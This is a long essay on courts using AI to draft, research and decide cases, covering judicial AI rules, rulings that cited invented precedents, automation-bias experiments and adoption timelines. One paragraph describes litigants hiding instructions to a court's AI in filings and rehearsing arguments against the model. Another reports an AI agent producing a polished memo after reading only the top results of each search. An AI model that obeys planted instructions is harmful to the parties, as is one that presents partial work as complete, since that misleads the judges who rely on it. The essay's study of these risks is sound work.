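Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's test has only one right answer, since it lets a judge weigh the place of the accident and other connections. Some of the judges marked as wrong may have been using the discretion the law gave them, so the true gap is probably smaller than 52 percent against 100 percent.

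A deeper objection comes from legal realism, the view that judges do and sometimes should depart from the letter of the law to avoid bad results. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, the California lawyer Ehrlich (2026) lists six things people want from a judge. AI does well on five: accuracy, faithfulness to the law, having no stake in the outcome, emotional discipline and speed. Ehrlich thinks it lacks the sixth, a conscience that recognises when a correct answer is unacceptable and looks for a lawful way round it.

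Kansas offers some support for this. Its supreme court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges in the experiment had already avoided it. But the court did so openly, basing its ruling on the right to a jury trial and giving reasons that anyone could criticise. The judges who avoided the cap without saying so did nothing to improve the law for later cases.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran take the model's resemblance to the students as a sign that it is a worse judge than the professionals, since few people would prefer to be judged by students. This is weak evidence, because students may follow precedent more carefully than judges in a one-hour exercise and still be much worse at running a trial or spotting a bad argument. The result does show that the model had learned the official account of judging, in which judges only apply rules.

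Posner and Saran suggest letting AI decide low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results. Their experiments support this use better than any wider one. Wyoming's rule is the kind a legislature writes when it wants no discretion, and GPT-5 applied it without error. A human judge could then correct the result on appeal in the rare case where the rule produces an outrageous one.

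### Why people still decide

Models now apply rules well enough that limited ability alone doesn't explain why courts keep disputed cases for people. The most immediate obstacle is the law. Estonia's "monopoly of justice" reserves judicial decisions to human judges. In an article summarised by Ellex, the lawyer Kendla argues that software could decide cases only with strict safeguards for judicial independence and impartiality. The EU's AI Act classes AI that helps courts apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble states that people must make the final decision. These laws stop courts from handing over disputes now, but legislators can change some of them, as Latvia's did for undisputed debts.

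Accountability is a weaker reason for keeping human judges than it sounds. As Euronews (2026) presents it, judges face appeals or discipline for their mistakes, while nobody knows whether to blame the programmer or the cloud provider when AI makes one. But an appeal corrects a wrong result whoever produced it, and judges are generally immune from being sued over their rulings, so the people they wrong rarely get anything from them. Replacing judges with software would still take away officials whom the public can question, discipline or remove for a pattern of bad decisions. A government could partly make up for this by naming the official who approves the system and can switch it off.

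Public acceptance is harder to judge because most claims about it are guesses. Posner and Saran doubt that voters or politicians would accept a machine they can't influence through appointments. But somebody would choose the model and write its instructions, and that could give them more power than appointing any one judge, because every case would go through the same system. Political fights over judges might become fights over those instructions. This possible concentration of power is a good reason for caution even if people like the results.

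Contested facts are the strongest reason. Both experiments gave the model facts that the parties had agreed on or a court had already found, and the AAA started with disputes that need no witnesses. Ehrlich's argument also excludes trials. None of this evidence covers the plumber's case, where someone must decide whether to believe the customer about when the leak began.

People aren't very good at detecting lies either, and do only slightly better than chance in psychology experiments. But a judge can ask the customer to show where the water came out, send someone to inspect the boiler, or notice that both sides are avoiding the same question. A program that reads a finished file can do none of that. An LLM could be set up to ask questions, and Posner and Saran's method could be extended to test it fairly by having it run a mock hearing in which the researchers know what really happened.

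Parties might also manipulate the model. A party could hide instructions to the software in a filing, as the Shenzhen guidelines warn. Courts can catch some of these by converting filings to plain text and searching for hidden passages. A subtler method, impossible with a human judge, is to test arguments on the model before filing. If the plumber's lawyer knows which model the court uses, they can run 500 versions of the argument through it overnight and file the one that wins most often.

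Rehearsal would work best on close cases. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o upheld the unrepentant defendant's conviction in 72 per cent of runs when the precedent favoured him, so identical papers produced different outcomes. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it followed precedent more closely than it had as a judge. GPT-5 gave the same answer in every run of the accident case, even when they changed the instructions, which suggests that newer models are harder to sway where the law is clear.

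If one side tried to trick the AI, showing its draft to both sides would give the other a chance to expose the trick. Ehrlich points to an appeal court in Riverside, California, that already sends the parties a tentative opinion in every case and hears argument a month or two later. Ehrlich imagines the court announcing that AI wrote the draft and asking the lawyers what it got wrong. The judges would still have to read the papers well enough to follow the answers, and Ehrlich worries that the heavy workloads that lead courts to adopt AI will also leave them too little time to check it.

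## How much judges check, and who catches the errors

Ehrlich worries that overworked judges won't have time to check AI drafts. This concern applies to every court that uses them, because their main safeguard is a judge's review before a draft is issued. Many judiciaries now have rules about this review, but there is much less evidence on how well it works. That evidence consists mainly of rulings that went wrong and some experiments, few of which used AI drafts.

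### What the rules require

China's Supreme People's Court issued its main rule on AI in December 2022, in Opinions that set out a principle of "assistive trials", according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Judges may use the software's output only as a reference and may stop using it at any time. In his March 2026 report to the national legislature, the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

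England and Wales adopted a similar rule in October 2026 in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the statement's author, Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, will be the next Master of the Rolls. The statement bars AI from deciding the outcome of a case or displacing the judge's assessment of the evidence. According to Scottish Legal News, the responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI material, and may use only approved tools with web access switched off. Pilots have looked at how much human checking the output needs.

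The EU's AI Act covers software that helps a court research the facts or the law, or apply the law to the facts. It will require developers to design this software so that the people overseeing it can override it and stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Developers may avoid some of them by arguing that a tool does only preparatory work, and many people would describe summarizing a case file that way.

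UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, published guidelines for courts in 2025. They are voluntary, so the table lists what they recommend.

| Rules | Human decision | Record of checking | Telling the parties | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 Opinions and 2026 report | Required | Tools must be traceable | Tools must carry a description of their functions and limits | Ordinary appeal |
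| England and Wales, 2026 statement | Required, and the judge must verify AI material | Not among the main safeguards | Judges generally needn't describe their preparatory work | Ordinary appeal |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 of 2025 | Required, with human review of generated text | Automatic internal log when a judge drafts with generative AI | The judge chooses | Contestability as a principle, in practice through appeals |
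| UNESCO, 2025 guidelines | Recommended | Auditable systems recommended | Recommended | Recommended in general terms |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Human oversight required, and the preamble reserves the final decision for people | System logs, kept for at least six months | Required when the decision concerns an individual | An explanation of the AI's role and a complaint to a regulator, but no new appeal |

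All five sets of rules put a person in charge, but none clearly requires judges to record what they checked in a particular case. Brazil's log shows that a judge used generative AI, and the EU's logs will show what the system did. A judge who signed a draft after two minutes without opening the case file would leave the same log entries as one who checked it carefully.

Quebec's courts have a narrower rule, which lets judges use generative AI to correct or translate text they wrote themselves but not to analyse facts or draft reasons, according to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026). This makes checking much easier because the judge only has to reread a text they already know. The courts adopted the rule after the newspaper La Presse reported in March 2026 that a Quebec judge's decision cited invented cases.

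American federal judges have only interim guidance from July 2025, which isn't public. It cautions against delegating core judicial functions, according to *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026).

### Two federal judges and a correction that failed

On 23 July 2025, two American federal judges separately took faulty rulings off the public docket.

Grassley (2025), a letter from the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, lists the errors in a ruling by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey on a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they hadn't made, included quotations that didn't appear in the decisions it cited, and got the outcomes of some cases backwards. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his policy, and that an early draft had reached the docket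 without the usual checks. The policy, previously only verbal, is now in writing.

Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes an order that named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case. The order also attributed four phrases to the law that don't appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. The state pointed out errors two days later. Wingate (2025) blamed a law clerk's use of the AI tool Perplexity and "a lapse in human oversight", as this draft too had skipped the normal review.

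Judge Wingate's office replaced the order the next day, but the corrected version still cited a case that doesn't exist. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month. In October 2026 the federal appeals court set aside the injunction that followed and gave the case to a different judge, but did not sanction Wingate.

The failed correction is more worrying than the original mistake. Judge Wingate's staff knew by then that the text contained invented material, and they could have found the remaining fake by searching any legal database. They probably missed it because they had about a day to make the correction. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attaches a printed copy of each cited case. Printing the cases would expose an invented one, but it wouldn't reveal that a summary had left out a witness.

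The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings although neither draft had gone through its normal review. A signature is therefore poor evidence that a judge has checked the text.

### Orders that a lawyer wrote

In Georgia, invented cases reached a court through a lawyer. Judges in many American state courts rely on lawyers to draft orders for them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. This practice is much older than LLMs, and rules about which AI tools a judge may use don't cover it.

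In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia Court of Appeals case, a wife had tried to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband hadn't tried hard enough to find her before serving the papers by publishing a notice. The trial judge refused in an order that the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) dates to May 2024. The order relied on two fictitious cases, and the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have written it. Lynch had cited both cases in an earlier filing, so the judge had two chances to look them up.

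The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal. Lynch's reply didn't address the point, and 11 of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. In June 2025 the appeal court set the order aside, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum allowed.

The wife might well have lost if the order had cited real cases that didn't support it. She hadn't supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one a Georgia appeals court normally presumes the trial judge followed the law. The fictitious cases were enough to rebut that presumption.

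Two more Georgia cases followed within a year. In May 2026 the state's Supreme Court set aside an order denying a new trial to a woman convicted of murder, because the trial court had used a prosecutor's brief that cited nonexistent cases. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court also suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months. In June the Court of Appeals called it "regrettable" that a trial judge had signed another such order. Berman's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026) also mentions an American litigant who forfeited the right to complain about fictional cases in a ruling, so a party who notices such errors too late may have no remedy.

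### A leftover sentence in Argentina

In the Argentine province of Chubut, a judge sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery in June 2025. The defence appealed, objecting to the security camera footage and to an expert's comparison of the images. While reading the part of the judgment that dealt with those objections, the appeal judges found a sentence that a chatbot had evidently written to the trial judge: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". Neither side had raised it, according to the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025).

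The appeal court annulled the conviction in October and ordered a new trial. Since April, the *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) of Chubut province's Superior Tribunal de Justicia had required judges to review AI output critically. The appeal judges reasoned that they couldn't verify how the trial judge had arrived at the reasons, however complete those looked.

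In March 2026 the province's top court overturned the annulment. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* holds that a breach of the AI rules invalidates a judgment only if it caused concrete harm or seriously affected a constitutional guarantee. A judge's deliberation is secret, so judges needn't disclose the tools they used. A new appeal panel must now consider the defence's original complaints.

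This is a defensible reading of the law on nullity, because the leftover sentence proves that the judge used a chatbot, not that anything in the judgment is wrong. But it leaves parties with no way to enforce the rules, because the court requires judges to exercise real and critical control before ruling but won't let anyone ask a judge how they did so.

### India and Brazil

In August 2025 an Indian trial court dismissed an objection by citing four judgments that don't exist. One citation, as the Supreme Court of India later printed it, gives the year of the law report as 1071. The losing side complained to the High Court, which accepted that AI had invented the judgments, told trial courts to be careful, and upheld the decision after considering the merits itself. The Supreme Court then took up the case and temporarily stopped the trial court from relying on the disputed report, according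 to Verdictum (2026).

A few months later the Supreme Court took a firmer line in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), saying that a tribunal had "yet again" relied on fake AI-generated precedents. It set aside both the company tribunal's judgment and the judgment on appeal, and directed the Bar Council, which regulates lawyers, to draw up guidelines, according to the OECD's *Indian Supreme Court Overturns Rulings Based on Fake AI-Generated Legal Precedents* (2026).

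In Brazil's best-known case, from 2023, a lawyer who had lost in a federal court found that the judgment cited precedents of the Superior Court of Justice that ChatGPT had made up. The judge called it a mistake caused by overwork, and the national judicial council opened an investigation.

| Ruling | Who found the problem | How long after | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, June 2025 | The defendants | 22 days | The judge withdrew it the next day and issued a new opinion in August |
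| Mississippi, July 2025 | The state, then a news site | 2 days for the first errors | A faulty correction, then a new judge 15 months later |
| Georgia, May 2024 | The wife, on appeal | Within 13 months | Order set aside, new hearing, fine for the lawyer |
| Chubut, June 2025 | The appeal judges | About four months | Conviction annulled, then the annulment overturned |
| India, August 2025 | The losing side | Before the High Court ruled | High Court upheld the result, and the Supreme Court took the case |
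| Brazil, 2023 | The losing side's lawyer | Unclear | Investigation by the national council |

In all six cases, someone outside the judge's office found the error, usually the side that had just lost. The courts disagreed about what to do next. India's High Court thought it enough that the result was right, while India's Supreme Court and Georgia's appeal court set rulings aside. Setting a ruling aside seems better when the invented case supported a disputed point, because the losing side never got a real answer to its argument. It would be excessive if the invented case were one of several citations for a point everyone accepted.

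### Why these cases can't give an error rate

Ho and Martin mention a database of more than 1,800 decisions worldwide that discuss alleged or established AI hallucinations. Many of these decisions concern filings by lawyers or by people without lawyers, so the total is far larger than the number of faulty rulings. Nobody has a count of rulings written with AI to compare that total with.

Even with that count, the number of known cases depends on three other things:

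known cases = AI-assisted rulings × share with an error × share of errors that someone notices × share of those that become public

Suppose there were 100,000 AI-assisted rulings, ten of them known to be faulty. If half of all faulty rulings came to light, there would be 20, or one ruling in 5,000. If only 1% came to light, there would be 1,000, or one ruling in 100. We can't tell which error rate is right from the ten known cases alone.

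The chance of an error becoming public also varies by place. Three of the cases above come from Georgia, which may have more such orders than other states or may just have appeal courts that write about them. Judges can also make the evidence harder to find. Wingate removed his original order from public view and refused to restore it. The appeal court called itself "lucky" that the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

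The cases are also biased in the other direction, because errors that judges correct before signing never become public. They are therefore not evidence that judges usually fail to check.

### Errors that no party would notice

Most mistakes are much harder to notice than an invented case. If an AI summary of the plumber's case omits the customer's photograph of the leak, the judgment won't mention it. Judges often leave out evidence they considered and found unimportant, so the customer can't tell whether the judge dismissed the photograph or overlooked it.

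Ho and Martin had an AI agent analyse a government docket with 88,800 public comments, and in 18 minutes it produced a polished memo with quotations and precise citations. When they inspected the agent's steps, they found that it had read only the top ten results of each search. A judge who saw only the memo would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. They also found that when a question included a fabricated holding, a model accepted it and reasoned from it. A judge's AI assistant could therefore accept a lawyer's fake precedent and explain it convincingly.

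Catching an error also requires someone with a reason to look for it. The winning side has none, and in an undisputed case nobody may read the order closely. People without lawyers may not realise when an order cites a real case that doesn't support its point. Even a lawyer would struggle to spot a small bias that runs through thousands of rulings. If a drafting tool proposed damages 5 per cent too low in every injury case, each award would look reasonable and no single appeal would reveal the pattern.

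### Experiments on checking

An ideal experiment would give some judges an AI draft with planted errors, give others the same file without a draft, and count the errors that remain. Very few such experiments with sitting judges seem to have been published.

There is better evidence that even a meaningless number can influence a sentence. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked 52 German legal professionals to sentence a fictional shoplifter. Each threw a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded so that the total was always 3 or 9. They then considered whether the sentence in months should be above or below that total before choosing one. Those who threw 3 chose 5.3 months on average, and those who threw 9 chose 7.8, nearly 50% longer. A recommendation from court software seems much more credible than dice, so it could well have a larger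 effect, but a judge in a real case knows far more about the defendant than the volunteers did, which could reduce it.

The same risk assessment can move judges in opposite directions, depending on the defendant's wealth. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 American judges a description of a convicted defendant, who was either relatively poor or relatively well off, with or without a risk assessment. The assessment reduced the share of judges who would jail the well-off defendant from about 60 to 44 per cent, but raised the share for the poor one from about 46 to 61 per cent. The assessment may have changed how judges interpreted poverty. Automation bias alone can't explain this result, and a check only for excessive agreement with the software would miss it.

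People may also defer to advice in general, whether it comes from a machine or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The third group were civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. If this holds for judges, a draft from a law clerk could influence them as much as one from an LLM.

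The closest experiment with legal work is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), in which 127 law students completed legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, a research tool that draws on a legal database, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Students using o1-preview handed in more invented material than those without AI, while students using Vincent AI handed in about as much as those without AI. The students could have checked each source, but some evidently didn't. Today's models are far better than o1-preview, but people may check less when there are fewer errors.

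The bail trials in Dane County and Utah did involve real cases. They found a modest effect, which may understate the influence of an AI draft because a printed score is much less persuasive than several pages of reasons.

### Testing whether review is real

A court could learn a lot about its reviews from the minutes available per case, the share of drafts that judges change, the reasons they log, random audits and the use of appeals. Some of this needs better records than most courts keep. *Trazabilidad, validación humana y uso defendible de inteligencia artificial y agentes* (Peralta, 2026) proposes traceability and human validation as a minimum standard for legal work with AI.

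Suppose a court has ten judges who decide 12,000 disputed small claims a year, all with AI drafts. The figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | What the court finds |
|---|---|
| Time | 80 minutes per case, of which the hearing takes 45 |
| Drafts changed | Judges change the result in 4 per cent, only the wording in 10 per cent and nothing in 86 per cent |
| Logged reasons | In 70 per cent of cases the judge's logged reason is the single word "agreed" |
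| Random audit | 15 wrong results in 300 rulings |
| Appeals | 240, of which 60 succeed |

Each judge has 1,600 hours a year for 1,200 cases, or 80 minutes per case, and 35 of those minutes are left after the hearing. If the average file has 12,000 words and the draft has 1,800, reading both at 225 words a minute takes 61 minutes, so even a conscientious judge has time to read only the draft and about half of the file.

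**Drafts changed.** The 86 per cent figure, like the low revision rate in Volokh's argument, is weak evidence of quality on its own but useful when the court combines it with an audit.

A busy judge who has checked everything might still log only "Agreed", so that entry doesn't prove carelessness. The log would be more useful if judges entered the decisive fact before opening the draft and the system recorded how long the draft stayed open. If reading a draft takes eight minutes and half were open for under five, the court would know that judges hadn't read those in full.

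To audit the rulings, the court picks 300 at random. A judge from elsewhere decides each one from the file and the hearing recording, without seeing the draft. Judges can reasonably disagree, so a small panel reviews every difference and counts only the clear mistakes. If it finds 15, the estimated error rate is 5 per cent, or about 600 wrong results a year. With a sample of this size, the true number could be between about 370 and 970.

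The court can now estimate how many errors its judges catch. The judges changed the result in 480 cases. If every change was a correction, the drafts had 1,080 wrong results and the judges caught 44 per cent of them. If some of the changes made a correct draft wrong, the judges caught fewer.

**Appeals.** The 60 successful appeals corrected at most a tenth of the 600 errors. A court that estimated its error rate from successful appeals would get 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the actual rate. Many people won't pay a fee and wait months to appeal over a small claim, and people who don't know about a mistake can't appeal it.

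Reading every file in full would take judges 106 minutes per case, so the court would need about 13 judges instead of ten. An audit at two hours per ruling takes 600 hours, less than half of one judge's year, plus the panel's time. If a court has time for only one of these measures, it should probably choose the audit, because judges can raise their scores on the others by changing a few commas or typing longer reasons.

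To find out whether the software caused the errors, the court would also have to audit rulings from before judges used its drafts, since judges made mistakes then too. If the error rate was 3 per cent then and 5 per cent now, samples of 300 would be too small to detect the difference reliably. The court would need about 1,500 rulings from each period, and rereading them would take 6,000 hours, which would occupy nearly four judges for a year. A court with ten judges can't spare that many, so several courts that use the same software would have to share the work.

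## Comparing the dates in five court systems

Few courts have audited how well their judges check software, so the stepwise thesis's prediction about human review is hard to test. Its other two predictions are about the order in which courts adopt tools, so they can be checked against adoption dates. The table below gives the year each kind of tool first came into routine use somewhere in Estonia, China, Brazil, the United States, and England and Wales. "By" before a year means that a source describes the tool in use that year but doesn't say when its use began.

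Electronic filing alone doesn't count as a clerical tool here, because someone still has to sort the filings. Brazil authorised electronic case files in 2006, and parties filed 97.2 per cent of new cases electronically in 2021, according to Ferrari and colleagues. Counting electronic filing would put clerical work first almost everywhere, but that would prove little, since software can't do much with a paper file.

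*Towards fully digital courts with AI* (Lauri, 2026), a set of slides by an adviser in the Estonian justice ministry, lists translation, anonymisation, transcription and an AI assistant as current uses, and drafting as the next step. The slides are dated 18 June 2006, clearly a mistake for 2026. In *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) interviews Zhuang Liu, who co-wrote the study of Shenzhen's judges. The interview gives 2024 as the launch year of the city's drafting system.

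| | Clerical tools | Research and summaries | Drafting | Recommendations | Orders without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | By 2026, Lauri | By 2026, Lauri | None yet, Lauri | None | Allowed from 2014, Riigi Teataja, but first use undated |
| China | 2019, Ferrari and colleagues | 2015, Ferrari and colleagues | 2024, 第一财经 | 2006, Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice | None |
| Brazil | 2019, Ferrari and colleagues | By 2021, Ferrari and colleagues | By 2022, Salomão and colleagues | 2019, Ferrari and colleagues | None |
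| United States | By 2024, eFileTexas | By 2025, Jaitley and colleagues | Pilot from 2026, LAist | 1976 on paper, Minneapolis Fed; by 2017 in software, Ben-Michael and colleagues | None |
| England and Wales | Undated | By 2026, mostly informal, Sargeant | None | None | None, though Parliament allowed them in 2022 |

Brazil has the same date for clerical tools and recommendations because VICTOR both sorts documents and suggests a theme for each appeal. Some accounts put its launch in 2018. Brazil's date for research comes from Athos, a tool at the Superior Court of Justice that groups appeals raising similar questions. The court used it for 40 per cent of the new recurring legal questions it recognised in 2020 and 2021.

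The "none" for China in the last column is debatable. Human judges still make the rulings in Hangzhou, as far as outside observers have seen, and national rules treat AI output only as a reference. But Ferrari and colleagues repeat a claim that a "Robojudge" in the city can decide disputes over online shopping and copyright.

The English row is the least certain. Probation officers there have long used a scoring system called OASys in their reports for sentencing judges. The table leaves it out because it rates risk and doesn't propose a sentence. County courts also enter default judgments for fixed sums without a judge, and large creditors can request them electronically, so software may already enter some of these judgments without anyone looking at the individual case.

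### Whether clerical tools came first

Only Estonia's dates can be used to test whether clerical tools come before tools that decide, because the other four systems have no automated orders. Estonian law has let software issue payment orders since 2014, whereas the table's evidence of transcription and translation tools dates from 2026.

That apparent refutation is uncertain because nobody has published the date of the first automated order, and the courts may already have had sorting software by then. The EBRD, a European development bank, describes the payment order procedure as fully digital and handled by a single court department. A defender of the thesis could reasonably count software that takes in claims and checks the forms as a clerical tool.

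Germany, which isn't in the table, is a better counterexample. Some of its courts began processing payment orders by machine in the 1980s, long before courts had usable software for transcribing hearings. But the machine presumably registered the claim as well as printing the order. In this procedure, courts seem to have handed over the clerical work and the order together because one program can do both.

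The prediction that courts skip no step fits the dates less well. Nothing suggests that Estonian judges had software for research, drafting or recommendations in 2014, when the law allowed automated orders. Twelve years later, drafting software is still only planned, and the only sign of recommendation software is a slide headed "Case Outcome Probability & Citizen Guidance". If the courts used their new power soon after 2014, they went from processing forms to issuing orders without the steps in between.

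China, Brazil and the United States all had recommendation tools before drafting tools, which is also the reverse of what the thesis predicts. The gap is about three years in Brazil and much longer in the other two.

These dates are rough, but correcting them probably wouldn't reverse the result. Suzhou's intermediate court was already testing AI drafts in loan, labour and lease cases in late 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings*. China also had older programs that generated judgments, as part of a 2015 system for finding similar cases. Both came well after the sentencing software that a court in Zibo introduced in 2006.

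The two faulty federal rulings of July 2025 suggest that unofficial AI drafting in the United States began before the 2026 pilot in Los Angeles. But products made for judges are still new. Furman reports in *AI Opinion-Drafting Tools Are Emerging, but Will They Gain Traction With Judges?* that even judges who like generative AI don't think it is time for AI-written opinions yet.

The evidence on review is mixed. Estonia fits the prediction that review becomes lighter only at the later steps, since a person looks at an automated order only if the debtor objects, while Lauri calls human oversight "essential" for the AI tools now in use. The American evidence goes against the prediction, but it comes from two separate court systems, and the prediction is about a single one. In Fulton County, Georgia, software reportedly processes most documents without staff, while judges in the Los Angeles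 pilot are supposed to check what the program drafts. A court that processes its filings without staff but still checks its drafts would settle the point, and there are probably several.

### Written rules and learned models

Rule-based automation and learned models have followed different sequences, and combining them hides this.

Courts adopted rule-based automation in almost the reverse order. German courts used it for payment orders in the 1980s, Zibo's sentencing program was probably of this type, and Estonia's law on automated orders followed in 2014. Programs that copy filings onto the docket came later, with early tests in Florida in 2017. This order makes sense because payment orders and even sentencing guidelines are easier to turn into written rules than transcription is.

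Learned models fit the thesis somewhat better. Chinese courts could search for similar cases from 2015, used AI transcription in a Shanghai criminal trial in 2019, and began drafting with LLMs in 2024. No learned model issues orders alone. But risk scores don't fit, since Dane County's commissioners were getting them by 2017. VICTOR doesn't fit either, because it began suggesting themes for appeals when it began sorting documents.

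The thesis fits best for LLMs that courts themselves have chosen. Estonia, for example, already uses an assistant and plans to add drafting. Singapore's small claims tribunals started with translation and added summaries later. South Korea has a phased plan that starts with legal research, according to The Korea Times. In the next phase, AI will organise case records and summarise the main points, and in later phases it may check judges' draft rulings for logical errors. Judges would write the rulings themselves under that plan, whereas in Shenzhen the software writes the draft and the judge checks it.

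Judges who choose their own tools don't follow this order. Ferrari and colleagues describe Brazilian judges who used personal subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to summarise documents, compare witness statements, find inconsistencies and draft questions for witnesses. Comparing witness statements is close to deciding whom to believe, a task that should come near the end if the thesis is right. Judges in Pakistan also asked JudgeGPT for both legal explanations and outcomes within the same months.

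The good fit for official LLM tools is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Courts planned these tools after years of warnings about robot judges, and several had rules that allow AI for support work and keep decisions for people, so they may be following the order because they believe in it. The record is also short, since most of these tools are less than three years old.

### What explains the order

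The thesis implies that courts start where mistakes do the least harm. This fits the English plan for automatic convictions, which covers only minor offences such as travelling without a ticket, and Estonia's 8,000-euro limit on payment orders. It doesn't fit the recommendations column. Kentucky was scoring defendants to help decide who waits for trial in jail, and Zibo's judges had a program that recommended prison terms, long before any court in the table had software to summarise a file. Low stakes also can't explain how Estonia divides debt cases between software and judges. Software can order a debtor who doesn't respond to pay 8,000 euros, but a human judge decides even an 80-euro claim if the debtor objects.

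In that line, the absence of a dispute explains the payment orders in Estonia, Germany and Latvia, and the English rule that a defendant must plead guilty before software can convict. But it doesn't explain the "none" for Brazil or the United States, where many debtors also ignore claims against them. It doesn't explain the other four columns either, since courts use software to transcribe, summarise, draft and score in disputed cases.

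Shenzhen may have started using AI to draft judgments before American courts did partly because its drafts are easier to check. Zhuang Liu told 第一财经 that the reasons in a Chinese judgment can't cite earlier cases, so the software mainly has to find the right article of a statute, and many judges reported that it rarely invents one. American opinions need precedents, which LLMs have often made up. Chinese judges still have to check that the article fits the case.

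But ease of checking can't explain why courts also use tools whose output is very hard to check, including the risk scores and research assistants in the American row.

Courts themselves most often cite caseload pressure as the explanation. Brazil had about 83.8 million pending cases in 2023, according to Ferrari and colleagues, and the average judge closed more than 2,000 a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 56 minutes for each ruling, including the hearing, compared with 161 minutes in Shenzhen, though the two countries may count cases differently. China's courts accepted 37.486 million trial and enforcement matters in 2025, 10.8 per cent more than in 2024, according to Zhu (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*.

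Payment orders made up much of the caseload of Estonia's courts. Luha reports that the district courts received 37,538 civil matters in 2025, 6.5 per cent more than in 2024, which implies about 35,200 in 2024. They also received 47,380 applications for payment orders in 2024. These applications were therefore about 57 per cent of the combined total for that year, which is a strong reason to automate them.

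Zhuang Liu says that some courts in China's central and western cities have less need for AI because their workloads are lighter, and that some also lack the digital files it depends on. This makes it more plausible that workload pressure led Brazil and China to build drafting tools early.

Caseload pressure is a much poorer explanation for which task courts hand to AI first. Brazil's judges have the heaviest caseload in this comparison, but its courts issue no automated orders. India's lower courts have a backlog of about 40 million cases, yet the national AI research assistant for judges was still in pilot in July 2026. Even in Shenzhen, judges who handle small loan cases have shown little interest in the system, because these repetitive, high-volume cases need hardly any complex reasoning. A simpler program that fills in forms might help these judges more.

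Legal limits explain most of the "none" entries in the last column. Chinese judges are responsible for life for the quality of their cases, so a court cannot easily issue a judgment that no judge has approved. Brazil's judicial council banned AI in criminal sentencing and risk assessment in 2020, partly in response to the Loomis case in Wisconsin. This ban helps explain why Brazil's recommendation tool sorts appeals rather than defendants.

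Riigi Teataja records that on 4 February 2014 Estonia's Supreme Court struck down a rule that let law clerks fix the costs of a civil case. The law allowing software to issue payment orders took effect on 31 May. On 26 June, Riigi Teataja records, the court also struck down the rule that let assistant judges fix costs. For the rest of that year, an Estonian court could let a program order a debtor to pay, but it couldn't let an assistant judge decide what one side owed for the other's lawyer. This is consistent only if an unopposed payment order isn't really a judicial decision. Kalamees and Sein reported that some Estonians saw the procedure that way.

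So the legal limit depends partly on what lawmakers choose to call a decision, and they can change their minds, as Latvia's did in 2026. Even when the law permits automation, courts may not use it. Parliament allowed automatic convictions in England in 2022, but the table entry is still "none" because ministers haven't made the regulations.

The technology available at the time best explains the dates. Deciding whether a deadline has passed needs only a comparison of two dates, which computers could do in the 1980s. The Public Safety Assessment needs only nine facts and some addition. Transcription required good speech recognition and fluent drafting required LLMs, both of which came later. This explains why Estonia could allow automated orders twelve years before its courts planned to draft judgments with AI.

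Technology doesn't explain why countries with access to similar LLMs use them so differently for drafting, which is routine in China, at the pilot stage in the United States and not officially done in England. Who buys the software is probably part of the reason. Ferrari and colleagues attribute the American courts' slower uptake of purpose-built systems partly to fragmented management, which leads to many local trials. China's Supreme People's Court, by contrast, set a goal for every court to use AI by the end of 2025, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Germany's thirty-year lead over Estonia on payment orders also needs some explanation other than technology.

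Available technology and the absence of a dispute together explain more of the table than any other pair of factors. Technology determines the earliest date a court could have used each tool, and the absence of a dispute explains which cases software may finish alone. Low stakes explain the least, although people usually give them as the reason to expect a stepwise order.

### Courts that stepped back

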